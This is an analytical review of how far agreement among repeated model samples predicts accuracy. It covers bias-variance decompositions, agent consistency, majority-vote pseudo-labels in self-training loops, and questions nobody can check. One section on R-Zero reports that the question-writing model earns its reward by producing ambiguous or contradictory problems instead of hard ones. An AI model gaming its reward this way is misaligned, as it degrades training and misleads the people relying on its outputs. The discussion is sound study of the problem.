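Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a question into two parts. *Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* measures how much individual samples differ from that average. Statisticians usually use this split to compare models trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues use it to compare samples from a single model.

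To average letters, one can write each sample as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose that the correct answer is A and that a model answers A in 20% of samples and C in 80%. The average answer is then (0.2, 0, 0.8, 0), while the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Adding up the squared differences gives

bias² = (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 1.28.

The variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their own average, here 0.32. The total error is the sum of the two, 1.6, so variance accounts for 20% of it. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction "error-incoherence", but *variance share* is a plainer name. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so questions that the model always gets right don't affect the result.

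If the wrong samples were spread evenly over B, C and D, the total error would still be 1.6, but the variance share would rise to 47%. In general, if *p* is the single-sample accuracy on a question and *m* is the probability that two wrong samples match, the variance share is

(1 + *p* − (1 − *p*) · *m*) / 2.

More scattered errors mean a lower *m* and a higher variance share. But the share also rises with accuracy, so it doesn't measure scatter alone. If a model is right in 90% of samples and makes the same mistake in the other 10%, its variance share is 90%. On a question it never gets right, the share can't exceed 50%, however varied the wrong answers are.

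This calculation uses squared distances, while the paper's main charts use a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both.

### Longer reasoning goes with more variance

The study covered three reasoning models from the first half of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question in GPQA and each of 5,700 MMLU questions, the researchers prompted the models with ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers per set, for a total of 30. In the main version of the test, the three commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing a letter, so their answers could show uncertainty.

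The models also worked on SWE-bench, where they have to fix reported problems in real software projects. For each attempt, the researchers recorded which of the project's automated tests the new code passed and failed, then calculated bias and variance from these results.

The questions were sorted by the average length of the model's reasoning and divided into equal groups. The variance share rose with length on the multiple-choice questions, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the rise was nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

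Questions with longer reasoning were also harder for the models. On any one question, lower accuracy alone would reduce the variance share, so its rise suggests that wrong answers scatter more on harder questions.

However, mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the same pattern. When the key is wrong and a model consistently gives the true answer, the calculation counts the whole error as bias. Models make few real errors on easy questions, so a handful of wrong keys could account for much of the measured error and keep the variance share low. The same number of wrong keys would matter much less on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes.

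To separate length from difficulty, they also split each question's samples at the median length and calculated the variance share for each half. The share was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by the number of actions gave the same result.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that longer samples may disagree more because of the questions themselves, whichever model wrote the samples. A short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support almost any of them. This is a fair objection to the idea that long reasoning makes models inconsistent, but it matters less for voting, because disagreement among wrong answers lowers vote share whether the model or the question causes it.

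Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4, so the results don't show that letting a model think for longer makes it less consistent. This effect was much smaller than the difference between short and long samples for the same question. Reasoning that runs unusually long for a given question may therefore be a sign of trouble, even though a larger budget helps overall.

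A user who draws every sample from the same prompt should expect less disagreement than Hägele and colleagues measured, because some of their variance came from changing the worked examples in the prompt. Ding's data on GPT-4.1 mini showed how often the plurality answer can change when a different person writes the prompt.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then tested smaller and larger Qwen3 models on each group. This grouping doesn't use the answer key, so it avoids the problem of sorting questions by the tested model's own failures.

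Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of their error, so a larger share was systematic. On the hardest questions, the variance share stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

The result for easy questions matches that of Tan and colleagues, who found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions but about as many self-consistent ones. Results may differ on the hardest MMLU questions because they require longer reasoning, which gives samples more chances to diverge.

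In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the evidence from the hardest questions is too weak to justify the emphasis the "Hot Mess" paper places on it. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the variance share fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 are noise.

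Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three kinds of evidence show a clear increase with capability. In one experiment, small models learned to imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm, and the larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Neither is much help in judging whether wrong answers to hard exam questions match. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion, that greater capability does not consistently make errors less varied, fits the data better.

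### What a larger variance share means for a vote

Combining samples reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues showed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, then compared ten separate groups of the same size. The variance between groups was inversely proportional to the number of answers in each, as expected in theory, while the bias stayed the same.

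Voting won't necessarily fix errors that come largely from variance, because the variance doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a model's samples are split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% among four options. The variance is 0.745 whichever option is correct. If the 30% option is correct, variance makes up 53% of the error and a vote over many samples picks the right answer. If the 20% option is correct, variance still makes up 47% of the error, but the vote picks a wrong answer.

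The vote share approaches 0.3 in both cases, low enough that a careful user would distrust the answer. Scattered errors on long tasks are therefore a reason to treat low agreement as a warning, but they don't show that the plurality answer is likely to be right.

A rising variance share doesn't even mean that confident errors are becoming rarer. Consider two invented questions, each with an easier and a harder version:

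| Question | Correct samples | Samples with one wrong answer | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, easier version | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Second, easier version | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| First, harder version | 20% | 80% | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Second, harder version | 20% | 80% | 1.28 | 0.32 |

On the easier versions, all the error is bias, so the variance share is zero. On the harder versions, the total variance is 0.64 and the total error is 3.2, so the variance share is 20%. But the number of systematic errors has doubled, so a user who accepts answers with a vote share of 0.8 would accept two wrong answers instead of one. The total bias has also risen, from 2 to 2.56, which the variance share does not show because it is a ratio.

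To find out whether high agreement is still trustworthy on harder tasks, researchers would have to count the wrong answers with a high vote share at each level of difficulty, because the variance share can't show this.

RobertM makes a related criticism with the example of a model that has a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it scores as highly incoherent on the measure, although it almost never fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the example of the broken model but defends the measure because it is meant to describe what failures look like, not how often they happen.

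Another co-author, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract used "incoherence".

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) accepts the basic finding but objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. The distinction also matters for voting, because scatter from careless slips needs a different remedy than scatter from guessing. The correct answer will probably win the vote if a model can solve the problem and only slips occasionally, but any option may win if the model is guessing.

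### Agents that repeat their actions

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied how consistently agents behave on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two texts. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its final answer.

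Four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) each attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained at least four. This measure differs from vote share, because an agent can search in ten different ways and still give the same answer every time.

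Across all questions, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time when they were consistent and 41% to 65% of the time when they were inconsistent. Difficulty explains part of this gap, since models are more likely to be correct and more likely to be consistent on easy questions. Mehta therefore also compared questions of similar difficulty. On 36 of the 200 questions, the four models' average accuracy was below 40%. For these hard questions, the table shows each model's accuracy when consistent minus its accuracy when inconsistent, in percentage points, under two grading methods.

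| Model | Consistent and inconsistent cases | Gap, original grading | Gap, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 and 24 | −5.6 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19 and 11 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 and 12 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 and 22 | −4.2 | +11.5 |

Under the original grading, three of the four models seem to be less accurate when they act consistently. Of the 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on a hard question, 52 were wrong. But each model has so few of these cases that a single one can change its accuracy on them by 5 to 11 points, which is about the size of the gaps in accuracy.

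Mehta's grading rule had a larger effect. The original rule counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so it rejected "Pasek and Paul" when the reference was "Pasek & Paul". Under the lenient rule, which gives credit for enough shared words, consistent runs were more accurate for all four models. Mehta estimates that about 30% of the 52 errors were mismatches of this kind. That leaves about 36 real errors among the 61 consistent cases, or roughly 60%.

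Grading mistakes like this tend to be concentrated among the hard questions. If an oddly written reference answer makes the grader reject a correct answer from all four models, their average accuracy on that question drops and the question counts as hard. Their agreement on the correct answer then looks like a confident error. The same problem can affect any study that defines difficulty by low scores.

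The definition of difficulty also makes many consistent errors likely, even with perfect grading. Mehta measured difficulty by the failures of the same four models, so a question that two of them get right in every run can't be among the 36. Most of the remaining consistent cases must therefore be wrong, which is the selection trap again. The study provides little evidence that consistency becomes misleading on hard questions, although it shows that agents often repeat real errors.

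Those repeated errors may explain why voting helped so little. A vote over three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points, and even with ten runs the largest gain was 4.4 points, for Llama. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a path leading to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for most models. Those answers were right 87% to 88% of the time for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, which was 6 to 14 points better than a single run, but the agent answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini, the same rule improved accuracy by only about one point.

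Claude was the most accurate of the four models, but 61% of its errors came from questions on which it acted consistently, compared with 25% for Llama. Mehta also tested how well various measures of consistency detected errors, and the best had an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude and between 0.69 and 0.78 for the other three. As with GPT-4.1, consistency was least useful for detecting errors in the most consistent model.

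These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that variance dominates on long tasks, because the agents needed only four or five steps on average to answer a HotpotQA question, far fewer than a typical software task requires. Mehta also ran the agents on 50 SWE-bench tasks, where they took between 10 and 82 steps on average. This part of the study measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, so it can't show whether consistent agents were more often right.

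### Reasoning models on contests of different difficulty

Better evidence on difficulty comes from Iwase and colleagues, who drew 64 or 128 samples per problem from reasoning models on sets of contest problems. They report the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of votes grows. The next table gives single-sample accuracy, then voting accuracy, for three of these models. Brackets show the fraction of errors that voting removed, calculated from the unrounded accuracies. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and FrontierScience-Olympiad is the set of olympiad-level science questions mentioned earlier.

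| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2026 | FrontierScience-Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% → 90% (53%) | 59% → 76% (42%) | 34% → 50% (24%) |
| Nemotron3-30B | 90% → 97% (66%) | 71% → 81% (35%) | 30% → 49% (28%) |
| Ministral3-14B | 35% → 58% (35%) | 27% → 46% (26%) | 9% → 14% (6%) |

Voting improved accuracy everywhere, often by much more than the three or four points that Bahuguna's small models gained on GPQA Diamond. On the science questions, only a third of GPT-OSS-120B's samples were right, but voting gave the right answer to half of the questions. We can't tell from these figures how scattered the wrong answers were, because the correct answer could have had about two thirds of the samples on half of the questions and none on the rest.

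But voting removed a smaller fraction of the errors on the harder tests. AIME and HMMT are the fairest pair to compare because both are mathematics contests, and for all three models voting removed a smaller fraction of the errors on HMMT. Brumo 2025, another mathematics contest, fits the same pattern, since Ministral3-14B scored higher on it than on AIME and voting removed 48% of its errors there. The sets are small, though. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

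On half of the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. The table doesn't report the vote shares of those wrong answers, so we can't tell whether low agreement would have signaled these errors.

Iwase and colleagues also examined how difficulty affects their own measure, which checks whether the model reaches the same answer again after they cut off the end of a solution and have the model rewrite it. For each problem, they calculated an AUROC for how well the measure separates correct samples from wrong ones. The average AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and test, and it beat every competing measure's average in 15 of them.

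This signal is weaker on problems that the model usually gets wrong. After the cut, correct answers recurred less often on these problems than on easier ones, while wrong answers recurred at about the same rate regardless of difficulty. Correct answers still recurred more often than wrong ones, even when the model's single-sample accuracy was below 50%.

The size of the gap determines how far the method can improve on an ordinary vote. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, that a correct answer comes back with probability *r*_C and that a wrong one comes back with probability *r*_W. Iwase and colleagues prove that a vote weighted by their measure, given enough samples, picks the correct answer if

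*p* > *r*_W / (*r*_C + *r*_W).

For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, correct answers came back 66% of the time on average and wrong answers 22%, so the correct answer would need only about 25% of the samples to win, instead of more than half. If the rate for correct answers fell to 40% on the hardest problems, the threshold would rise to about 36%. The method would still help on those problems but would recover fewer correct answers.

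Wrong answers were repeated more often in mathematics (about 25% to 60% of the time) than in science (15% to 40%). Iwase and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a miscalculation can stay consistent with the steps around it, while gaps in scientific knowledge lead to more varied mistakes. If this is right, whether errors repeat depends partly on the kind of mistake, which a general measure of difficulty wouldn't capture.

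These results don't establish how well vote share predicts accuracy on hard problems. The AUROC compares samples of the same problem, whereas a user deciding whether to trust a plurality answer needs to compare different problems. All five models are also open-weight and were well behind the strongest commercial models when the study appeared, so the results may not apply to those models.

Token limits kept Bahuguna from including reasoning models, and they can also distort the vote share. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 gave an answer in only 65% of samples. Qwen3.5-9B gave an answer in 59% when he raised its limit to 8,192.

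A strict length limit could make agreement look higher than it is. Bahuguna leaves samples without an answer out of the vote, which is reasonable when only a few are missing, as with his two main models. But the missing samples are the longest ones, and Hägele and colleagues found that long samples disagree the most. If a limit removes a third of the samples on a hard question, the rest may agree far more than the full set would. The vote share could then be highest on some of the questions the model struggled with most.

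## Majority labels on increasingly hard generated problems

Contest sets offer only a few levels of difficulty. Some training methods produce more, because a model writes the problems and gets a higher reward for ones that are hard for another model. These problems have no answer key, so the methods use the plurality answer as a *pseudo-label*, meaning they treat it as correct. Checking the pseudo-labels afterwards shows how the accuracy of the plurality answer changed as the problems got harder.

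### How the loop works

Several of these methods follow R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, describe its steps and examine why it eventually breaks down. Two copies of one language model act as questioner and solver. Both learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Each round works like this:

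1. The questioner writes problems, and the solver answers each one several times (ten in Li and colleagues' own runs).
2. The questioner trains on these results. Its reward is highest when the solver's vote share is 0.5 and falls as the share moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A penalty discourages problems with similar wording.
3. The updated questioner writes a new batch, and a filter keeps the problems with a vote share between 0.3 and 0.8.
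4. The solver trains on the problems that remain. A sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the plurality answer and 0 if it doesn't.

As the solver improves, its samples agree on more of the old problems, so in the next round the questioner has to generate harder ones to get the same reward.

The filter keeps only problems whose vote share falls within a fixed band, so label accuracy on those problems can't show how well vote share separates correct labels from incorrect ones. But if label accuracy falls with each round, a label with the same vote share is less likely to be correct than it was in earlier rounds.

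### Label accuracy by round

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to models that answer questions about images. *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a single model to write, answer and correct problems in mathematics, physics and other subjects. Both papers estimated how many plurality answers were right by comparing them with another model's answers.

| Method | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
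|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | | |
| AERO | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |

The VisPlay figures come from questions about the same 200 images in each round. If there was one question per image, chance alone would rarely produce the whole 11-point fall, but it could easily produce either of the two round-to-round changes.

The AERO figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues report them only for comparison, because AERO trains on a different kind of label. It prompts the model to solve each problem two more times, once with the statement that its most common answer is wrong and once with the same statement about its second most common answer. If the two new solutions reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. These labels were right 72% of the time in the first round and 51% in the fifth, a smaller drop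 than the majority vote's. But AERO discards problems on which the two new solutions differ, so some of its advantage may come from skipping the hardest ones.

The problems in both series were hard for fairly small models, but the researchers assumed that another model could answer them. Neither series therefore includes problems that no available model can solve. Mistakes in the reference answers can also make the figures too high or too low.

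### Harder problems, badly posed problems and a changed solver

Label accuracy can fall because the problems get harder, because more of them have no right answer, or because training has changed the solver.

He and colleagues provide a way to test the last explanation. They gave every version of the solver the questions from every round and measured its accuracy:

| Questions from | Untrained solver | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
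|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| Round 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Round 3 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 45.0% |

Training improved the solver on every set of questions, so a weaker solver doesn't explain the fall in label accuracy. Each version scored 3 or 4 points lower on the third set than on the first, which means the later questions were harder or more often badly posed.

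The majority vote's accuracy fell by much more than that, dropping 11 points between the first and third rounds. In VisPlay's algorithm, the solver from the previous round supplies the labels, so the relevant single-answer accuracies are 39.0%, 42.5% and 41.5%. Since single answers did not become less accurate, the drop could mean that wrong answers had become more systematic. But the gap between 39% for single answers and 72% for the vote is suspiciously large, and the two measurements may cover different questions or use different grading.

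To check whether R-Zero's problems had answers, Li and colleagues drew 200 from each round and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, whether each one was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. In a larger set of R-Zero's training problems, the most common faults were contradictions (29%), missing solutions (27%) and ambiguity (24%).

No plurality answer to a badly posed problem can be right, so label accuracy can't exceed the share of valid problems. Gao and colleagues don't report checking whether AERO's problems are valid, so some of its fall to 35% could come from badly posed problems, although they attribute it to increasing difficulty.

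The judge's instructions also classify a problem as invalid if the judge can't assess it reliably, which could include sound problems that are too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Badly posed problems explain only part of R-Zero's failure. Li and colleagues also measured label accuracy on valid problems alone, using reference answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. By round ten, R-Zero's accuracy was 2.06%, which is consistent with 2 correct labels out of 97. Their own method, R-Quest, started at an accuracy similar to R-Zero's and was still at 54.69% in round ten.

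The R-Zero solver had deteriorated by then. Its average score on seven fixed mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% before training to a peak of 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% in round ten. But a solver that still gets about a third of the benchmark questions right wouldn't be expected to fail on nearly all of its own valid problems. Those problems had probably become harder for it too, and the count also treats missing answers as wrong.

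Invalid problems can themselves make training less effective. In another experiment, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 problems, with 766 valid problems in common. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the second. Training on the repaired set raised the solver's benchmark average from 46.2% to 49.9%, while training on the original set raised it only to 46.5%.

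R-Zero's later rounds also cover a narrowing range of mathematics. In round five, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample of the training problems. The penalty for repetition compares wording, so the questioner could avoid it by rephrasing the same exercise. Label accuracy in the later rounds therefore depends heavily on how well the solver handles a few recurring types of exercise, and is a poor guide to label accuracy on hard problems in general.

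### Why an agreement filter keeps problems with no right answer

In R-Zero, filtering by agreement lowered the share of valid round-five problems from 39.5% to 27.64%. By Bayes' rule, an invalid problem was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter. If the filtered problems came from the same sample of 200, the filter kept 89 of 121 invalid problems and 34 of 79 valid ones.

For example, suppose the questioner generates the problem "How many whole numbers are there between 3 and 10?" without specifying whether to count 3 and 10 themselves. Five of ten samples exclude them and answer 6, while the other five include them and answer 8. The vote share is 0.5, so the questioner gets the highest possible reward and the problem passes the filter. If the problem explicitly excluded the endpoints, all ten samples would probably answer 6. The vote share would be 1, the questioner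 would get no reward, and the filter would remove the problem.

As the solver improves, its agreement with itself rises above the upper limit of 0.8 on more of the well-posed problems. Its samples can still disagree on an ambiguous or contradictory problem, because greater skill doesn't supply the missing information. The questioner can therefore earn its reward by writing flawed problems instead of difficult ones.

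AERO's filter would treat the example differently, because it measures how widely the answers spread. It scales the entropy of the answers from 0, when all 16 samples agree, to 1, when all differ. It then keeps problems that score between 0.3 and 0.7. An even split between two answers scores 0.25, so AERO would class the ambiguous problem as one the model had mastered. The same rule discards well-posed problems when the samples split between the right answer and a single wrong one. A badly posed problem can still pass if it produces three or four different answers.

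A user who saw a vote share of 0.5 would still have reason to doubt the answer, whether the problem is hard or flawed. These loops instead select problems with intermediate agreement and train on the plurality answer as if it were right.

R-Quest addresses this by first training the solver to flag invalid problems. From round four on, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's problems were valid. But the initial training used about 1,900 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had judged, so the improvement required information from outside the loop.

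### Existing problems with known difficulty

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of mathematics problems rated for difficulty on a ten-point scale, rather than generated problems. Its method, EasyRL, trains the model first on 2,000 easy problems with answers (rated 3.0 to 4.5), then on 18,000 harder ones without answers (5.0 to 10.0). Yu and colleagues could presumably score the pseudo-labels against the collection's own answers, which makes this series less dependent on another model's judgment.

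EasyRL draws two samples per problem and accepts the answer if they match. For the less uncertain of the remaining problems, it shows the model its own answers and asks it to pick one or solve the problem again. It leaves the rest for the next round. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Round | Label accuracy, full unlabelled set | Label accuracy, problems left over | Average difficulty of the leftover problems labelled |
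|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 6.58 |
| 2 | 46.0% | 29.5% | 6.71 |
| 3 | 46.5% | 14.1% | 7.43 |

The values in the third column fall because each round after the first contains only the problems on which the model was previously most uncertain. A weaker solver can't explain the fall, since the leftover problems in the first round are the full set, and label accuracy on that set then rose.

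External difficulty ratings explain little of the first drop in accuracy. The average rose by only 0.13 between the first two rounds, while accuracy fell by nearly 12 points. This suggests that disagreement among samples identified problems the model would get wrong, even among problems with similar ratings and after further training.

These figures don't give the accuracy of answers on which the samples agreed. Only 19% of the 18,000 problems, or about 3,500, produced matching answers in the first round, but EasyRL accepted 7,844 labels, so more than half of the labels came from the second step.

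This probably explains an odd result for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where requiring four matching samples instead of two lowered label accuracy from 31.9% to 28.2%. Under the stricter rule, agreement supplied about 20% of labels, down from about 40%, so more came from the second step.

### When a wrong label gives correct rewards

One argument is that training can still be useful with label accuracy this low. It concerns test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without an answer key. *TTRL* (2025) describes a version that takes a vote over 64 samples and trains on 32 of them, rewarding those that match the plurality answer.

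A wrong label can still lead to many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 12, the label is 15 and a sample's answer is 20. The sample gets no reward, just as it would with the right label. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which describes a related method that puts the rewards in the prompt as text, calls this a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, only 16.56% of its labels were right, but 71.71% of its rewards were. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20.00% and 73.33%.

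These numbers also imply that the wrong plurality answers on AIME 2024 had an average vote share of at most about a third, assuming every problem has the same number of samples. When a label is wrong, the only samples that get the wrong reward are those that match the label and those that give the right answer. Together, these made up about 34% of the samples on the wrongly labelled problems. Low agreement was therefore a warning sign for most of the wrong labels.

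The argument depends on this scatter. Two invented sets of ten samples illustrate this, each with one correct answer and a wrong plurality answer. R-Zero, VisPlay and EasyRL train with the adjusted reward, which subtracts the problem's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

| | Scattered errors | One dominant wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with the correct answer | 1 | 1 |
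| Samples with the plurality answer | 2 | 8 |
| Samples with other wrong answers | 7, all different | 1 |
| Correct rewards | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adjusted reward for the plurality answer | +2 | +0.5 |
| Adjusted reward for every other sample | −0.5 | −2 |

When errors are scattered, 70% of the rewards are correct, but this falls to 10% when one wrong answer dominates. The single correct sample then gets a strong penalty.

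Even in the scattered case, 70% is less reassuring than it seems, because all seven correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers. Training makes only two samples more likely, both of them wrong, and gives the correct sample the same penalty as the other wrong ones. The total push towards the wrong label is also the same in both cases (two samples at +2, or eight at +0.5).

A high rate of correct rewards is easy to achieve on hard problems. If a model answers correctly in 15% of its samples, a rule that gives every sample a reward of zero is correct 85% of the time but provides no training signal.

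Scatter does help in another way, because training pushes towards different wrong answers may partly cancel out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some labels are wrong only by chance, because the number of samples is limited. If no wrong answer is much more likely than the others, a new set of samples will often produce a different label, whereas a dominant wrong answer gets the reward every time.

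Repeated training can also make an error more systematic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more common and so wins the next vote by a larger margin. It proposes checking answers with external tools to break the cycle. Without such a check, training on plurality answers raises their vote share whether or not they are right, so the same level of agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after training than before.

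## Questions whose answers nobody can check

Researchers could measure label accuracy on generated problems because a stronger model supplied reference answers. If no person or model can answer a question reliably, a user has only the samples and their vote share. The user then has to rely on measurements from other questions to decide how far to trust a high vote share.

### The same samples in two worlds

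Suppose a model answers 100 such questions 50 times each, and 60 of its plurality answers have a vote share of at least 0.9. Exactly the same samples could occur whether 54 of those 60 answers (90%) are right or only 18 (30%) are.

This could easily happen. For example, 36 of the 60 answers may depend on the same unproven mathematical claim, in which case they are all right if the claim is true and all wrong if it is false.

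The vote share, the spread of the other answers, the token probabilities and anything else a user can calculate from the samples are the same in both worlds. More samples wouldn't help, because the model would give the same ones in either world. A user therefore can't tell from agreement alone how accurate the model is.

When a question has only one right answer, low agreement shows that many of the samples are wrong, even without an answer key. All the right samples must match, so their share of the samples can't exceed the vote share. If the vote share is 0.3, at least 70% of the samples are wrong. High agreement doesn't show that the samples are right, because they could all be wrong even with a vote share of 0.9.

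A few known answers would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose a user could check ten of the 60 answers, chosen at random, and concluded that they were in the first world if at least seven were right. That conclusion would be wrong about one time in 200. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a check before anyone relies on agreement in a new field. It works in finance, where experts know the answers, but not for questions that nobody can answer.

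### From checkable questions to harder ones

The alternative is to measure how often answers with a given vote share are right on checkable questions, and to assume that the same holds for the others:

P(right | vote share, uncheckable) = P(right | vote share, checkable).

A weaker assumption is that a high vote share multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor in both groups. The user still has to guess what fraction of all plurality answers is right. If the factor is four, an answer with a high vote share has a 63% chance of being right when 30% of all plurality answers are right, but only an 11% chance when 3% are.

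The main argument for expecting agreement to track accuracy on questions nobody can check is that checkability depends on people, not on the model. A published proof can make a question checkable overnight without changing the model's samples. There is no obvious reason for a model's errors to change in kind where human knowledge ends. Vote share also kept some value as a predictor of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which excluded questions that most non-experts could answer.

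But the things that stop people from checking an answer may also make models fail. If no book or paper contains the answer, the training data probably don't either. Developers can't reward a model for right answers that they don't know, and Del and colleagues credited that kind of training for why vote share performed better in mathematics. If experts share a mistaken belief, a model that learned from their writing may repeat it in every sample. Pseudo-labels also became less accurate on harder generated problems, which is another reason for doubt.

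These objections apply most strongly to carrying over an exact percentage. It is more plausible that answers with high agreement are still somewhat more likely to be correct than answers with low agreement, but that is also an assumption.

### A test on unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare test of such an extrapolation, although it uses the verdicts of model judges instead of vote share. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and selected 500 that were at least two years old and had attracted many readers. Some askers want a mathematical proof, while others want the title of a novel they only partly remember.

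A judge model screened the candidate answers in three stages. It first inferred what question each answer seemed to address and compared this with the actual question. It then looked for errors of fact or logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It repeated each check three times, and an answer had to pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested the screening's reliability on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a large set of very hard questions with an answer key. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 31% of the approved answers were right. Reviewers with relevant expertise or the original askers then checked 91 of the 144 unsolved questions that had an approved answer, and accepted answers to only 10 (11%). Using the HLE figure to predict accuracy on the unsolved questions would have produced an overestimate of almost threefold.

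The exact percentage did not carry over to the unsolved questions, but the weaker assumption, that the judge was no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, may have held. The published percentages imply that on HLE the judge approved 34% of right answers and about 11% of wrong ones, so its approval roughly tripled the odds that an answer was right. If approval had the same effect on the unsolved questions, about 4% of all answers would have to be right for 11% of approved answers to be right. That 4% is not far from the result of a small separate check, in which reviewers accepted one of 100 answers that four models had given to 25 of the questions.

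The comparison is rough, because the 91 questions were not a random sample and the answers came from a different mix of models.

*UQ* takes votes among several verdicts on one answer rather than among repeated answers to one question, so it doesn't show how vote share behaves on unsolved questions. On HLE, when o3 judged each answer five times and a majority decided, 26% of the approved answers were right, and 57% of all right answers were approved. Requiring all five verdicts to be favourable cut the share of right answers approved to 14%, while the share of approved answers that were right stayed at 26%. Full agreement among the verdicts therefore didn't make approval noticeably more reliable, although only 34 answers passed the stricter rule.

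### Wrong answer keys

The figures for HLE also depend on its answer key, which contains mistakes. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the key for about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. In a later review by the exam's organisers, experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health. When the key is wrong, a judge model's approval of a right answer counts as a mistake, so the screening may have been somewhat better than the 31% figure suggests.

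The organisers' selection method probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and models nearly always fail a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The organisers would then keep 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, raising the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

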